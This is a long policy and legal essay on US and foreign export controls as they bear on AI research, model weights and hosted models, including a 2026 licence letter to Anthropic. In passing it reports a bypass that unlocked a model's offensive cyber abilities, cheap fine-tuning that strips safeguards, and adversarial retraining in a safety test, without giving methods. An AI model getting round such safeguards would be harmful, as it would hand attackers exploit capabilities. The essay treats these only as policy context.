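The fundamental research exclusion covers the period before publication, when a laboratory's foreign members are already discussing results. It goes back to NSDD-189, President Reagan's 1985 directive. As quoted in UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, the directive makes classification the means of controlling information from federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and places no other restriction on unclassified results "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

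That qualification allows export controls. During the 2016 revision, one commenter claimed that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it had funded. BIS rejected this claim because the government can also control unclassified technology under the EAR. A foreign student's access to unpublished results therefore depends on the exclusion in BIS's own regulations, which BIS could amend.

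BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* sets out the exclusion for fundamental research. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, and of a kind whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish, be free to do so, and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion covers the technology and software that come out of the project, but not a prototype, and not controlled technology that someone brings in to start the work. If a chip company shares a secret process with a university, the university may need a licence to show that process to a foreign student, even though it will publish what the student discovers.

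Some kinds of review leave the exclusion intact. A university may temporarily delay a paper while it protects a patent. A sponsor may check that the paper does not accidentally disclose the sponsor's confidential information. Federal laboratories may use their agency's review system. BIS dropped a proposed condition that researchers be free to publish without delay after a commenter pointed out that papers are delayed for many reasons unrelated to sensitivity.

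Research loses the exclusion for as long as a sponsor has the right to forbid publication of the results. Limits on who may join the project can also remove it. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its staff that the exclusion does not apply if they accept a sponsor's right to approve publication or rules about team members' citizenship. Research that the government funds under specific security controls regains the exclusion once the researchers have met those controls and are free to publish.

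Pre-publication self-review can therefore create export-control problems. An author who considers whether a paper is dangerous but remains free to publish it keeps the exclusion. But BIS's list of permitted reviews does not include review by a university committee that can stop a paper for security reasons, like the one at South Korea's POSTECH. If an American university set up such a committee, its researchers would arguably not be free to publish a paper until the committee cleared it, and foreign colleagues might need licences in the meantime for any listed technology in it. Withholding a single dangerous section has a similar effect, because results that a researcher or institution decides to restrict become subject to the EAR. A laboratory can keep the exclusion most easily by publishing everything without a security review.

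Companies can use the exclusion too. Before 2016 the EAR had separate provisions for universities, federal laboratories and businesses. BIS replaced them with one test that applies wherever the research takes place, though it still presumes that university research is fundamental unless the facts show otherwise. Companies don't get that presumption, their employees have often signed confidentiality agreements, and their managers usually decide what employees may publish. To rely on the exclusion for a training method, even a company known for its openness would have to show that it intended to publish the method and had left the researchers free to do so.

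A company may also change its mind about publishing. Suppose a foreign engineer works for six months on a method that the company intends to publish, and then the managers see a competitor succeed and decide to keep the method secret. From then on the method is subject to the EAR. If it is listed, the company may need a licence to show the engineer anything further, even though the engineer already knows most of it.

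### Why one reader can need a licence when a million do not

The best defence of requiring a licence to share information with one colleague but not to post it publicly is practical. A licence is useful only if the information can be kept from people who are refused one, and nobody can do that once it is on a public web page. If American engineers needed licences to discuss a paper that any foreign engineer could download, the burden would fall on the Americans.

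Secrecy is also some evidence that information is valuable. When BIS explained which system descriptions the EAR cover, it called a holder's willingness to share technology readily with competitors "a fairly reliable test". A firm that guards a process from its rivals probably has something a foreign government would want. The inference is weaker for AI developers, because some give away expensive models to attract users or undercut a competitor.

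A colleague can also learn things that a document leaves out. BIS justifies its review of foreign employees by arguing that there is no more effective way to disclose sensitive know-how than to work side by side. An engineer who works in the laboratory hears which experiments failed and can ask why. This is a good reason to treat a year in a laboratory differently from a journal article. It is less convincing for model weights, because a stranger who downloads them gets the same file as an employee.

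Some commenters criticized the publication exclusion during the 2016 revision. One called internet posting a "loophole", because a site might be obscure and the EAR set no minimum time for the material to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS nonetheless confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR. It conceded that its definition did not appear to address material posted by someone other than the rightful owner, but said that other laws covered such cases.

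In principle, a company can avoid applying for a licence by publishing the document. Few manufacturers would give away a valuable process just to avoid an application. A developer of open-weight models has much less to lose, because it plans to give the model away anyway. The deemed-export rule can affect whom the developer hires to work on the unreleased model and how it shares files in the office, but it has no effect on the release.

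Some critics think the rule already restricts too much. A Just Security article cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. It favours closer vetting for the few employees who could copy weights or disable safeguards, and warns that treating every foreign national as a risk would drive researchers to competitors. The estimate shows how many people a broad rule might affect, but it includes naturalised Americans and green-card holders, to whom the deemed-export rule does not apply.

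Members of Congress have mostly pushed for tighter rules for universities. Mondaq describes a proposed amendment to the 2026 defence bill that would have required universities to track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report their later work for designated foreign organisations. The amendment, which Congress did not adopt, covered research relating to items under dual-use export controls. It was aimed at the knowledge researchers take with them when they leave, which neither licensing a document nor reviewing a paper can retrieve.

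### The same training method in four cases

Suppose researchers have developed a new method for training a reasoning model and want to explain it to a colleague in California. The colleague is a Chinese citizen on a work or student visa who has not later gained citizenship or permanent residency in another country and does not work for an employer on the Entity List. No licence exception applies.

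| Who holds the method, and when | Assumption about the method | Licence to show it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group that will publish, before posting | Listed technology that needs a licence for China | No | Fundamental research exclusion |
| Company that will not publish, before posting | Listed technology that needs a licence for China | Yes | Deemed export to China |
| University group, after posting the method online | Listed technology that needed a licence for China while unpublished | No | Publication exclusion |
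| Company, after changing its mind and posting the method online | Listed technology that needed a licence for China while unpublished | No | Publication exclusion |

Before the university posts its paper, the method and the colleague are the same in both institutions, and the colleague could do the same things with the knowledge. Only the company needs a licence, because it plans to keep the method secret. The university would need one too if a sponsor had reserved the right to stop its paper.

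Posting removes the licence requirement only for the information the company posts. If its paper describes the method but leaves out the settings that make it work, the company may still need a licence before it tells the colleague those settings. Posting the method on Friday also would not excuse explaining it to the colleague without a required licence earlier that week.

The table assumes that the method is on the control list. Few methods would be listed merely because they are useful for AI, since the list covers only what its specific entries describe, and many of those entries cover only "required" technology. If the method were unlisted, the company would probably not need a licence for this colleague either.

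### The prosecution of John Reece Roth

The best-known prosecution of a professor for sharing research with foreign students, *United States v. Roth*, arose under a different set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The State Department administers ITAR, which covers weapons and related technical data. John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to steer small drones with plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to change the airflow over a wing. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from the project and took some of its documents on a trip to China. In 2008 a jury convicted him on 18 counts, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison.

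A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2011. It ruled that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the government's munitions list. A researcher who disagrees with the university's export-control office about how the list applies therefore takes a risk by ignoring its warning.

The ITAR applied to Roth's project even though he worked at a university. Oklahoma State University explains that university research loses its status as fundamental research under those rules if the researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work and specific access and dissemination controls apply. The ITAR are also stricter than the EAR about nationality. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release as an export to every country where the recipient has held citizenship or holds permanent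 residency, so a release to the Chinese-born Canadian, whom BIS would treat as Canadian, is also an export to China. The State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Roth's conviction shows that a disclosure inside an American laboratory can lead to prison, but it concerned unpublished military data, so it is weak evidence of how prosecutors would treat a civilian training method under the EAR.

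### Transfers at home and publication in other countries

Britain has no general deemed-export rule. Its Export Control Order 2008 mainly covers technology that leaves the country, whether on paper or by email. A transfer within Britain can need a licence if the sender knows, or the government has warned, that the technology may be for weapons of mass destruction abroad. The government also screens many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they apply for a visa.

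The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 also mainly covers exports across the Union's border. It covers technical assistance to a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the Union, but only in connection with certain military or weapons uses. Britain and the EU exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research". Their research exemption is narrower than the American one because it excludes work directed primarily at a specific practical aim. An unpublished method for making a commercial model reason better would probably not qualify, even if its inventors planned to publish it.

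Japan used to treat most foreigners as residents once they had lived there for six months or taken a job with a Japanese employer, which left long-term students and staff outside its technology controls. Since May 2022, a Japanese institution may also need a licence to give controlled technology to a resident, including a Japanese citizen, who is under the strong influence of a foreign government or organisation. This test is based on the person's obligations, whereas the EAR test is based first on citizenship. Japan exempts public technology and disclosures made in order to publish, including journal submissions.

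China's Export Control Law of 2020 applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide controlled items, including technical data, to foreign individuals or organisations. The wording is broad enough to cover a transfer inside China. Chinese researchers who want to publish instead must still pass their institution's confidentiality review.

In 2024, Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act created a deemed-export offence. A person may now need a permit to supply controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country, with exceptions for fundamental research and for citizens of many partner countries. Unlike the United States, Australia also has a direct power over publication. Publishing technology from the military part of its control list requires approval. Dual-use technology can be published without approval, but the defence minister can prohibit publication by notice if it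 would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. If Australia listed model weights as dual-use technology, the minister could use a notice to stop a developer in Sydney from releasing them, provided that officials learned of the release before the upload.

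## Export controls applied to AI models in 2025 and 2026

The United States has put AI models under export control twice. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS added the weights of the most advanced models to the Commerce Control List, using criteria that any developer could check. BIS abandoned the listing before anyone had to comply with it. The listing shows how hard it is to control weights without restricting their publication. In June 2026, the Commerce Department wrote to a single company, Anthropic, and required a licence for two named models that customers used over the internet. The government lifted the requirement after 18 days. The letter raised the question of whether someone who only sends prompts to a model receives an export.

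### The January 2025 entry for weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mainly with advanced chips. It also covered model weights, the values a model learns in training, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. The entry applied to weights whose training took 10^26 or more operations. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

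BIS concentrated on weights because they are the hardest part of a model for a rival to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, or others can work them out, but training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. A government that had the architecture and code but lacked those chips could not train the weights it needs to run the model.

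BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for what a model can do. Developers know this number in advance because they set a computing budget before training starts, but it is a rough measure. BIS cited a general consensus that more computing improves performance for a given architecture. However, architectures and methods change, and BIS itself credited closed developers with algorithmic advances that get more capability from the same computing. An efficient developer could therefore stay below the limit and still match the capability of a less efficient competitor's controlled model. BIS promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

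It set the limit at 10^26 because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make threats to national security considerably easier to carry out.

A developer needed a licence to send controlled weights to anyone in any country. BIS would presume approval for 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and much of western Europe, and presume refusal elsewhere. (One passage of its explanation describes presumed refusal for every application, but the more detailed description exempts partners.) A company with its headquarters in the United States or a partner country could hold the weights without a licence in most of the world if it stored them under specified security measures, but not in Macau, China or the other countries under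 a US arms embargo. BIS said the rules were this strict because weights are easy to copy.

### Published weights and a limit that moved

None of this applied to weights the developer had published. An American company needed a licence to give a controlled model to a firm in Poland, which was not among the 18 partners, and BIS would presumably refuse it. The company could post the same weights online without a licence.

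BIS explained why it left publication uncontrolled. It knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones and that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could use open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on them. These were reasonable grounds for allowing publication in early 2025, but they depended on open models staying behind closed ones. The government said only that it would monitor the risks and assess what to do if they grew.

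Publication also affected closed models. Under a note to the entry, BIS did not control a closed model if it was trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the capability of the best published model. The comparison relied on a combination of widely used benchmarks. A company could classify its own model, using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to decide. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model when a better one was free. The limit would therefore have risen whenever anyone, in China or elsewhere, published a stronger model. If the entry had still been in force when Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, that release could have freed some American closed models from control.

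BIS wanted to exempt from control closed models that were less capable than the best open one, but the note compared the number of training operations instead of capability. For example, an efficient developer might publish an excellent model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations, while a less efficient company has a weaker closed model that took 1.5 × 10^26. If the "number needed" is what the efficient developer used, the weaker model remains under control although a better one is free to download. BIS could have avoided this result by estimating the number from typical rather than efficient training, but its explanation did not settle which estimate applied.

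In another note, BIS let companies build closed models on published weights without bringing the result under control, provided they limited the additional training. The limit was 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the number in the note on the best published model, whichever was higher. Some law firms' summaries gave 10 per cent, but the Federal Register gives 25.

Suppose the best published model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and matching it would take the same number. A quarter of that is 3 × 10^25, which is more than the fixed allowance of 2 × 10^25, so a company may add as many as 3 × 10^25 operations.

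| Closed model | Training added to the published model | Total operations | Under control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's adaptation | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.45 × 10^26 | No, because the addition is within the allowance |
| Company B's adaptation | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Company C's model, trained from scratch | None | 1.45 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Company B's adaptation, after someone publishes a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to match | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | No, because the total is below the new limit and the allowance has risen to 5 × 10^25 |

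Companies A and C have used the same amount of computing, and their models may be equally capable, but only C needs a licence. BIS could defend the difference by arguing that A's model is mostly available already. That argument is fair for the base model but weaker for what A added, which could be the valuable part. The allowance depended only on how much training a company did. The Llama 2 experiment showed that a few hundred dollars' worth can be enough to remove a model's safeguards, and brief training on secret military data would also have qualified.

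### Staff, foreign developers and hosted users

Because the entry classed weights as technology, the deemed-export rule would ordinarily have applied when an American developer shared them with a Chinese engineer in its own office. BIS waived the licence requirement for employees of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners.

The relief depended on the employer. A Singaporean company's San Francisco office would have needed a licence for the same engineer. An American university would have qualified for the relief for a foreign postdoctoral researcher on its payroll, but arguably not for a visiting student it did not employ. Few universities could afford to train a model using 10^26 operations, so they were more likely to face the question when a company shared a model with them than when they built one.

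BIS also claimed authority over closed weights made abroad if the developer trained them on chips or servers subject to the EAR. It argued that nobody could reach 10^26 operations without such hardware. This formally extended the entry to companies in Paris or Beijing, answering the objection that national export law stops at the border, but BIS would have struggled to learn what a foreign company had trained, let alone punish it. A foreign developer could also take its weights outside the entry by publishing them, as DeepSeek already did.

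The rule gave BIS somewhat more influence over foreign companies that rented American computers. According to AGORA's copy of the regulations, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS told cloud providers to treat a request for help with training a controlled model as a warning sign if the customer was from outside the partner countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If so, it had to apply for any licence required or tell the customer to. A provider that ignored the warning risked liability for aiding a violation.

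BIS imposed no new restrictions on hosted access. It wanted people around the world to use even the most advanced American models through applications and APIs while the weights stayed in secure places. This was arguably the most coherent part of the scheme, since a host can monitor its users and cut them off. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did almost the opposite by requiring a licence for hosted access.

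### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule, and until January 2026 to meet its storage conditions for weights. Shortly before the May date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also promised to formally rescind and replace it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The government put the rescission on its regulatory agenda for 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, Federal Register, 2025), but the rescission did not come for another year and a half.

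During that time ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations, but officials were told to ignore it. Lawyers could still read it as the government's only published definition of a controlled model. The entry produced no record of licences, refusals or violations, so there is no evidence on whether the limit was set at the right level or whether the employee relief would have let weights leak.

BIS issued the rescission in mid-November 2026 as part of an interim final rule on remote access to chips. The National Law Review (2026) reported that it removes ECCN 4E091, the country tiers, the claim over foreign-made weights and the licence exception that had covered weights held abroad. It was due to take effect on publication, which was scheduled for 19 November. It leaves no list entry written for model weights. Weights might still fall under another entry if they met its terms, for example as technology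 required for a controlled product, but developers can no longer compare their models with a figure on the list.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department can also control an item without listing it, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for specified items or transactions. The department can issue these letters quickly and without a general definition of what is dangerous. However, the letters give other companies little guidance on whether they will receive one too.

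Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that a US company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The bypass reportedly unlocked the models' full cybersecurity abilities, such as finding undiscovered software flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

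On 12 June Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to export or re-export Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to transfer them within a country. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said that it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, and it switched off both models for every customer. Fable 5 had been available for a little over three days, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*.

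The government justified the licence requirement on national security grounds, citing emerging technologies and the danger that foreign military-intelligence services would obtain the models. Anthropic said that complying was difficult in practice, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. That is plausible, because a payment card and an internet address suggest where a customer is but don't show whether a person in Chicago holds a green card or a student visa. A business customer may also have staff of many nationalities using one account. The ordinary deemed-export procedure avoids this difficulty because the employer knows its engineer and can ask for a passport. The department formally required only a licence, but a company that cannot identify its foreign users can comply immediately only by shutting off access for everyone.

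On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the government had approved use of the model by a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not relax the requirement for Fable 5, which had been on general release. On the same day, another AI developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. No letter compelled it to do so, but a June executive order had set up voluntary cooperation of this kind, and Anthropic's shutdown presumably made cooperation look attractive.

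The government lifted the requirement on 30 June, and access to the models returned.

The episode shows that a licence requirement can take effect quickly when the company keeps the weights. Officials learned of a problem after the release, and within days nobody could use the models. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, a letter three days later would have come too late and would probably have had no legal effect. But the department could not stop the users it feared without also stopping hospitals, universities and software firms in the United States.

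### Whether a model is technology

Mayer Brown reports two legal grounds for the letter. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, on military intelligence. The department did not rely on ECCN 4E091, which was still in the regulations. That entry would have been of little use because it covered model weights, and BIS had not controlled hosted access.

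Either ground could support the letter only if there was a controlled item and someone was exporting, re-exporting or transferring it, and both conditions are doubtful.

The 2018 act defines technology as information, tangible or intangible, that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown objects that the letter did not identify the item for which Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were necessary. The firm also thinks this was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was almost certainly not meant to cover chatbots.

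The department had two plausible answers. It could say that a model includes its weights, which are information necessary to run it. This follows the Diffusion Rule and seems sound enough for the weights, but it helps little here because Anthropic was not giving customers the weights. Alternatively, the department could say that the controlled technology was in the models' output. A model that writes code to break into a computer network may produce the kind of information that export law restricts, as Just Security had argued about tests on unreleased models. Mayer Brown offers a similar narrow reading, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive output and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

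The second answer is better, but it justifies a narrower requirement than the one the department imposed. If the department had required a licence only for exploit code, a foreign lawyer could still have asked Fable 5 to summarise a contract. The department could reply that Anthropic cannot separate dangerous answers from harmless ones once users can get around the safeguards. That may have been true in the first days after the discovery, but the argument would become less convincing as Anthropic repaired the bypass.

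A listing on the Commerce Control List would have raised fewer of these doubts. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet classified elsewhere on the list. Developers would then know in advance which models to withhold. But they would also know how to design a model that just misses the criteria, a problem that a letter to a single company avoids.

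### Whether hosted access is an export

A customer in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives only text. BIS had considered comparable services in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026. It took the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's older advice on computing services, in which BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Cloud companies arranged their business around these opinions.

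The letter departed from this position by treating access through an API as a release. There is a reasonable argument for distinguishing advanced models from rented computing capacity. Someone who rents capacity supplies the program and the data and gets back the result of their own work, while a model's user may supply one sentence and get back know-how they did not have. If an American engineer wrote the same exploit code a model might produce and emailed it to a foreign client, export law might apply. The old opinions concerned access to software and computers, and do not necessarily exempt every answer that a hosted system produces.

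But this argument also concerns the model's answers, and gives no reason to treat opening an account as an export before the user has asked anything. BIS does not count theoretical access to ordinary technology as a release, but the letter required a foreign person to have a licence to use the model, whatever they asked it.

Both law firms regard the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, as evidence against the department's reading of existing law. The bill would amend the 2018 act so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked the power. A pending bill is weak evidence on its own, since legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency already has in order to end an argument. WilmerHale reports that BIS itself lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought a change in the law was necessary, which is stronger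 evidence. Congress had not passed the bill by 18 November 2026.

The department's view would affect many organisations besides Anthropic. On a broad reading, any company that lets foreign customers use an AI service, or foreign employees maintain one, might need licences. Cybersecurity products would be the most exposed, because attackers can also use tools that find flaws for defenders. Universities could still publish their research without a licence, but a foreign student might need one to use a commercial model in the laboratory where the research was done.

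### A military-intelligence provision with worldwide effect

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert it to a military-intelligence user or purpose in certain countries, including China and Russia. A tool that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to an intelligence agency, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for this concern.

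It is less clear whether that worry supports a requirement for every foreign person in the world. The department could argue that diversion by its nature passes through third countries, since a Russian agency would use a front company in Cyprus or a stolen password in Canada rather than open an account under its own name. BIS used the same reasoning in 2025 to justify worldwide licensing of weights, after Chinese companies bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries.

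Still, the provision is tied to particular countries and uses, so a requirement that ignores both is hard to justify under it. Mayer Brown says there is no precedent for using it to impose a worldwide requirement on every foreign person. The requirement also did not match the risk very well, since it covered a Canadian paralegal but not an American citizen working for a foreign intelligence service. The exemptions of 26 June also count against it, because they let Anthropic's foreign engineers use Mythos 5 two weeks after the department had included them in the requirement. The department may have spent those two weeks checking the engineers, or it may never have had a particular reason to include them. Urgency does not expand the department's power under the regulation, even if a licence requirement meant to buy time can fairly start out too broad.

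The letter would have been easier to defend if it had required a licence only for customers in the listed countries and for users whom Anthropic had reason to suspect. But it would then have had less effect on well-disguised buyers, and might not have stopped anyone who had learned of the bypass.

### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it filed suit against the government in Washington, DC. It wanted the federal court there to strike down the order, and gave notice that it would also request an injunction to stop officials enforcing it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control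 Reform Act and other laws.

The case was brought by a customer, Legion, rather than by Anthropic. Anthropic had more at stake, but it also had to negotiate with the department over exemptions and future releases. Legion had lost a service it depended on and had no such relationship to protect. It complained that each further day of the shutdown disrupted its product, but a party seeking an injunction needs to show harm, so the complaint is poor evidence of how much the shutdown harmed customers generally.

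The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies. Legion therefore had a better chance arguing that the department had no power to issue the order than arguing that the order was unreasonable. To rule on the department's power, the court would have had to consider what counts as technology and as an export.

*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* was still pending when the government lifted the requirement on 30 June. Courts often dismiss a challenge as moot once the government has withdrawn the order, though they sometimes continue if the government could easily issue it again. Legion could argue for continuing because the department could send a similar letter to another company at any time. The letter sets a precedent for what the department is willing to do, but without a ruling on the merits, its legality remains unsettled.

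### What the November 2026 rule covers

The BIS rule that repealed the entry for weights also introduced a control on remote access to computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS set the limit at 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), its standard measure of a chip's computing power. It takes 2,500 chips to reach that limit if each has a TPP of 4,800, one of the levels at which BIS controls data-centre chips. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low. The Diffusion Rule had let companies ship more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

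The control continues after delivery. If a data centre in another country has the chips and later starts renting this much capacity to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission. Centres that already rent out this much capacity to Chinese companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how data centres check their customers. If a centre will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping.

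BIS has a stronger legal case here than the Commerce Department had with Anthropic. Chips are certainly subject to the EAR, and export law has long restricted what buyers do with controlled goods, so BIS does not need to claim that a Chinese customer who rents a chip has imported it. WilmerHale still doubts that the 2018 act supports every part of the rule, because some parts appear to regulate computing services, which BIS used to say were outside the EAR. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

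According to the two legal summaries, the rule does not require a licence to publish model weights or treat the use of a hosted model as an export. A Chinese company's subscription to an American chatbot is not covered merely because the chatbot is capable. The rule could still cover hosted models through the chips that run them. WilmerHale notes that the rule can apply when a data centre serves a permitted customer who trains or provides AI models for a company in one of the restricted countries. A host that serves Chinese businesses at a large enough scale might therefore need to count the computing used to produce its answers. BIS exempts systems that only rank or recommend existing products and content, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content, so most language models would not qualify.

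The rule may affect future open-weight releases more than the repealed entry for weights would have, because it acts before release, when a control can still make a difference. A Chinese developer that cannot rent enough chips in Malaysia may train a smaller model or finish it later, and so have less to publish. But the rule affects only developers who need foreign data centres. A developer that has enough chips at home, or has already finished training, can still publish its weights.

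## How AI companies decide what to publish, compared with universities

Unless a licence requirement or other law restricts it, an AI company decides for itself whether to publish a paper, whether to release a model's weights publicly, and which staff may use a model before release. As in a university, the reviewers work for the organisation that wants the result published or withheld. Özcan and colleagues complain that developers often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has shown that the conditions for a safe release exist. Practice differs considerably between companies, and between a single company's papers and its model weights.

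### Whether a paper may appear

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said they could not imagine the company now publishing its work on the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

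Managers also blocked some papers outright. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes these as papers that contained sensitive information about Gemini, DeepMind's own family of models, or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. These commercial criteria may happen to stop a dangerous paper, but they would also stop a harmless one that helped a competitor, or an unflattering comparison that a customer or safety researcher may need to see.

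Berkowitz reports in *Shifting Tides* that DeepMind defended the rules, saying that researchers now waste less effort because they learn early which work they can publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Outsiders can count those papers but not the ones that managers stopped, and they learned about the embargo only because employees talked to a newspaper.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe a safety test in which they retrained one of the company's models to be as harmful as possible. Because an attacker might learn from the procedure, they gave only an outline of it and did not release the retrained weights. They judged that the benefit of openness about the test outweighed the remaining risk. A careful university group would do much the same, but OpenAI also had a commercial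 reason to keep its training methods secret, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed to the omissions.

Anthropic publishes some of its safety research, including work on filtering dangerous material out of training data. Other developers can use this research without learning how to build a Claude model. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, but it restricted the model, giving early access to a small group of trusted organisations so they could prepare their defences.

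The Chinese developer DeepSeek went further than most companies by submitting a paper on its R1 model to *Nature*. Tse and colleagues cite such peer review as an example of good practice. The journal published the paper in September 2025, almost eight months after DeepSeek posted the model's weights. The reviewers could therefore improve the public evidence about R1, but they had no influence over its release.

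### Whether to open the weights

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. When it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it relied on testing instead of delay.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked before release whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach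 "High" in either field. Under the company's rules at the time, the group advised the leadership, which then decided.

Meta has published the most detailed procedure. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate the risk each advanced model would pose without safeguards as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". A high-risk model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack with mass casualties, and Meta promises not to deploy it until safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate. Either official can then approve the model, ask for more tests or demand better safeguards.

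Some of Meta's criteria are specific enough for an outsider to check. In cybersecurity, testers start with simple hacking puzzles and give the model ten attempts at each. If its success rate is below 75 per cent in every category of puzzle, Meta rates the risk from intrusion and software flaws as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta treats the model as high-risk until it has gone through harder tests, such as breaking into a defended network of several machines.

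For a model that crosses the threshold in biology, Meta gives an illustrative standard of at least 80 per cent safe responses to one set of dangerous questions, and at least 40 per cent under typical attacks. A refusal standard offers little assurance once outsiders can retrain the model, so Meta says it will test safeguards for open weights against an adversary who does this. No known safeguard reliably withstands such retraining, so a model that Meta rates as high-risk should in practice stay closed.

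Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also manages the people who build the models and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* describes him as driving AI decisions at Meta. Meta adds a company-wide risk review, periodic checks by an internal governance team and oversight by the board, but the executive who gives final approval has a stake in the release, much as a university author has a stake in the paper.

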